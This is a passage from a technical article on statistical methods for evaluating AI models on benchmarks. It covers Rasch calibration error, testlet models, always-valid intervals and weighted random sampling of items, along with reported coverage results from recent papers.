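A joint posterior also includes only the errors that its calibration model allows for. That shared error arose because models differ in how well they do on hard items, and a Rasch calibration assumes that they do not, so its posterior would greatly understate the uncertainty in the difficulties. To include this variation, the evaluator can resample the calibrating models by family and re-estimate all the difficulties each time. The evaluator must keep each set of difficulties together, because drawing each item's difficulty separately would make the shared error average out.

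When calibrating new items, Jewsbury and Nydick keep the answers to them out of the ability estimate, so that a faulty item cannot distort the scale used to judge it. They draw abilities from the posterior based on the established items, fit each new item separately, and correct for the error in those abilities. In simulations, their intervals for item properties contained the true values at least as often as stated. An evaluator of AI models could add harder items to a bank this way, but the extra queries would not help estimate the ability of the model being tested.

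### Repairing the curve, and what a robust variance misses

Statisticians often guard against a wrong model with a robust variance estimate, which replaces the variance the model predicts for each answer with the squared residual (x − p)². In an adaptive Rasch test, this does not correct for a wrong slope. The test keeps p near ½, so the squared residual is close to ¼ whether the answer is right or wrong, and the robust standard error is about the same as the ordinary one. The error arises because a wrong estimate leads the test to choose items badly, and the residuals do not show this.

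To correct a wrong slope, the evaluator therefore needs to fit a better curve. The evaluator can estimate a discrimination for each item, or one for each type of item if there are too few models for that. Separate discriminations bring back the problem of overrated items, so the evaluator needs to shrink the estimates strongly toward their average.

### Repairs for related items

A robust variance does help with related items if the evaluator first adds the residuals within each group and then squares the totals. In the test with eight groups of five items and a correlation of 0.3, the correct standard error is 0.47 instead of the reported 0.32. Eight totals give only a rough estimate of the standard error, so the multiplier for a 95% interval should be about 2.4 instead of 1.96. The interval then extends 1.1 logits each way instead of 0.6.

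The selection rule has to choose all five items in a group before the model answers any of them. The total for each new group then has mean zero given the earlier groups, which restores the martingale property.

An evaluator with enough data can model the dependence instead. Psychometricians call a group of related items a testlet, and a testlet model gives each test-taker an extra effect u for each group:

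p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ + u − b))).

The group effects u have mean zero, and the computer averages over them when it calculates the posterior of θ. A standard deviation of 1.5 logits for u corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3 between two items of medium difficulty from the same group. The selection rule can then account for how little a fifth item from one group adds. But the evaluator must know which items belong together and estimate the size of the effects, which may be impossible if a group is hidden in the training data.

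Limiting the test to one item per template is simpler and often loses little information. In the earlier bank of 200 templates with five variants each, this limit restores 95% coverage for a 40-item test. The information falls by less than 1% for a model of average ability, because there are plenty of templates at its level, and by about 12% for a model of ability 2.

### Intervals that allow continual checking

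An always-valid interval has the right coverage no matter when the evaluator stops. Hsu and Shekhar (2026) explain the general construction in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*. For each candidate value, the evaluator keeps a running measure of the evidence against it. The measure starts at 1 and is never negative. If the candidate is the true value, the measure does not increase on average, so by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The interval consists of all candidates whose measure has not reached 20.

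A Rasch test already calculates such a measure. For a candidate ability c, let

W(c) = M / L(c),

where L(c) is the likelihood at c and M is the average likelihood over the prior. Suppose c is the true ability. A right answer changes L(c) to L(c)p and a wrong one changes it to L(c)(1 − p). When we average the new value of W(c) over the two answers, each probability cancels with the same factor in the denominator. The result is the sum of the two possible new values of M, divided by the old L(c). Those two values add up to the old M, so W(c) stays the same on average.

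By Bayes' theorem, W(c) is also the prior density at c divided by the posterior density at c. The always-valid interval therefore contains every ability at which the posterior density is more than a twentieth of the prior density. The interval stays valid under any selection and stopping rules that use only the record so far.

After 100 matched items, with an N(0,1) prior and an estimate at the prior mean, this interval extends 0.61 logits each way, compared with 0.38 for the ordinary one. It would need about 280 items to be as narrow as the ordinary interval. If the estimate after 100 items is 3, it extends 0.85 logits each way. A badly centred prior makes the interval wider but does not reduce its coverage. Wrong difficulties, a wrong response curve or related items still invalidate it.

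### Estimating the full-bank score from random draws

All these repairs keep the response model and try to make it more accurate. An evaluator who wants the full-bank score can instead draw items at random with known probabilities and get an interval whose validity doesn't depend on the response model.

Let the bank have N items, and let zⱼ be 1 if the model gets item j right and 0 if it does not. The full-bank score is T, the average of all the zⱼ. In each round, the computer gives every item a probability qⱼ above zero, using anything it has learned so far, and draws one item. It then divides the answer by N times the probability of that item. The expected value of the result is

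the sum over all items of qⱼ × zⱼ/(N qⱼ) = the sum over all items of zⱼ/N = T.

An item that the computer rarely draws gets a large weight when it does appear, and this exactly offsets its rarity. Predictions can make the estimate more precise. If pⱼ is the predicted chance of success on item j, the corrected estimate from one draw is

(average of all the predictions) + (zⱼ − pⱼ)/(N qⱼ).

The second term has an expected value of T minus the average prediction, by the same cancellation. The sum is therefore unbiased however bad the predictions are. A bank of four items, three of which the model gets right, shows the effect:

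| Item | Answer | Chance of drawing it | Predicted success | Weighted answer | Corrected estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | right | 0.4 | 0.9 | 62.5% | 73.8% |
| B | right | 0.3 | 0.8 | 83.3% | 84.2% |
| C | wrong | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0% | 30.0% |
| D | right | 0.1 | 0.7 | 250% | 142.5% |

The last two columns both average 75%, the true score, over the possible draws. The predictions reduce the standard deviation from 65 to 30 percentage points, and averaging over many draws reduces it further. The error in each round has mean zero given the past, so the running total of the errors is again a martingale. A normal interval then has the right coverage in the limit if no probability gets too close to zero and the average variance settles to a predictable value, which is a form of stability.

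The item-selection probabilities must be part of the test's design from the start. A maximum-information test selects one item with probability one and gives all others probability zero, so no weighting of the responses afterwards can produce an unbiased estimate.

### Measured coverage

Wu, Nair and Candès (2026) tested this approach on leaderboard models in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*. They trained a statistical model, which gives each AI model several abilities instead of one, on about 2,200 earlier AI models. They used its predictions to evaluate about 2,200 later ones, with 100 runs for each, on MMLU-Pro and on a combination of five other benchmarks. The draws favoured questions whose outcomes were uncertain and, early on, questions that would give the most information about the new model.

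Coverage of the 95% intervals was close to 95%, falling short by less than one percentage point at the smallest budgets. Coverage did not vary systematically with release date or accuracy. When Wu and colleagues divided the models into quarters by how well the initial predictions fitted them, coverage was between 94.6% and 94.8% in every quarter, while the saving in queries fell from 5.4-fold to 2.6-fold. Removing a major model family or the newest half of the earlier models left coverage within 0.6 points of 95%.

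They report savings of up to fivefold over uniform sampling, but their uniform baseline inflates this figure. It divides the number of right answers by the planned number of questions instead of the number drawn, so its variance is proportional to T rather than T(1 − T). For a model that gets half the questions right (T = 0.5), the plain average of a random sample has half that variance, which reduces a fivefold saving to about 2.5-fold. Against the strongest alternatives they tried, the gain was 1.8-fold to 2.4-fold.

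The smallest budgets tested were also about 240 and 300 questions, so the results do not establish coverage at 30 to 100 questions. The guarantee holds only in the limit, as the number of questions grows. Wu and colleagues calculated that a simple bound valid for any number of questions would give an interval of ±1.57 after 1,200 questions, which is wider than the score's entire range of 0 to 1.

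Their method can draw the same question twice. Excluding used questions without changing the formula led to serious undercoverage at moderate and large budgets. *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) corrects the formula by replacing predictions with the actual answers once they are known and by using probabilities over only the remaining questions. Coverage was then close to 95% on seven of eight datasets, including the two sets of language-model benchmarks.

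On the eighth dataset, a record of card transactions of which about 0.15% were fraudulent, coverage fell to 64.6% at the smallest budget, compared with 92.1% for uniform sampling. The predictor gave 39 of the 223 frauds a probability below 1%, so the method rarely drew them, and a run that missed them underestimated both the fraud rate and its own error. A safety benchmark on which a model almost never gives a harmful answer could cause the same failure. Uniform sampling was also more precise than the adaptive method on two of the other seven datasets.

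Researchers in active testing, which selects test examples for labelling and corrects for the selection, have had similar problems with weights. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) showed that a small, fixed model can guide the selection with little compute. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that adaptations of that method to longer generated answers did worse than uniform sampling. When the guiding model is confident about a question that is hard for the tested model, the question gets a small selection probability and a huge weight, like item D in the table.

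Liu and colleagues' alternative sorts the questions into five groups by how much a smaller model's answers vary in meaning, then samples at random within each group. The weights depend only on the share of each group that the evaluator samples, so one surprising answer cannot dominate the estimate. This saved 22.9% of the labelling budget on average, but they judged the method by squared error, so the saving doesn't show whether the intervals are valid.

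Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026) measured coverage in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*. For each labelled item, they compute the predicted loss minus its average over the whole pool, subtract a multiple of that difference from the observed loss, and then weight the result. Their 90% intervals reached 90% coverage within 500 labels on four tabular and image datasets, at least as quickly as those from the competing methods. They did not test language models.

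Always-valid intervals also exist for random draws. In simulated banks of 500 questions, Hsu and Shekhar found no single best rule for drawing questions, and uniform draws often did as well as adaptive ones. In one of their two constructions, very small draw probabilities make evidence accumulate more slowly and so widen the intervals.

### The price of random draws

When the Rasch model is right, estimates that ignore it need more items to reach the same precision. In one example, a large bank's item difficulties have a standard deviation of 2 logits, and the AI model's ability equals their average. After 100 items matched to that ability, the Rasch estimate of the full-bank score has a standard error of 3.0 percentage points. An estimate from 100 randomly drawn items, with the best possible selection probabilities and predictions, has a standard error of 3.7 points and would need about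 150 items to match the Rasch estimate. A plain average of 100 random items has a standard error of 5.0 points and would need about 270.

The full-bank score also has no latent scale, so an evaluator cannot use it to compare models that took tests from different banks, and replacing old items with harder ones changes what it measures. Faulty items count in full. If 5% of the answer keys are wrong, a model that knows every answer scores 95%, and a valid interval will contain that figure. Leaked items also count in full, and they raise the score.

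An evaluator who needs the ability scale can still use randomly drawn items to check the fit. Suppose an adaptive test of a new model includes 50 items drawn uniformly from the whole bank. The fitted response model predicts the share of these items that the new model will answer correctly, with a standard error of at most seven percentage points due to randomness in the answers. If the actual share differs from the prediction by more than about 14 points, the item difficulties or the response curve probably do not suit the new model. This check can be used even without records of similar models. Smaller faults would go unnoticed, including many large enough to invalidate a narrow interval.
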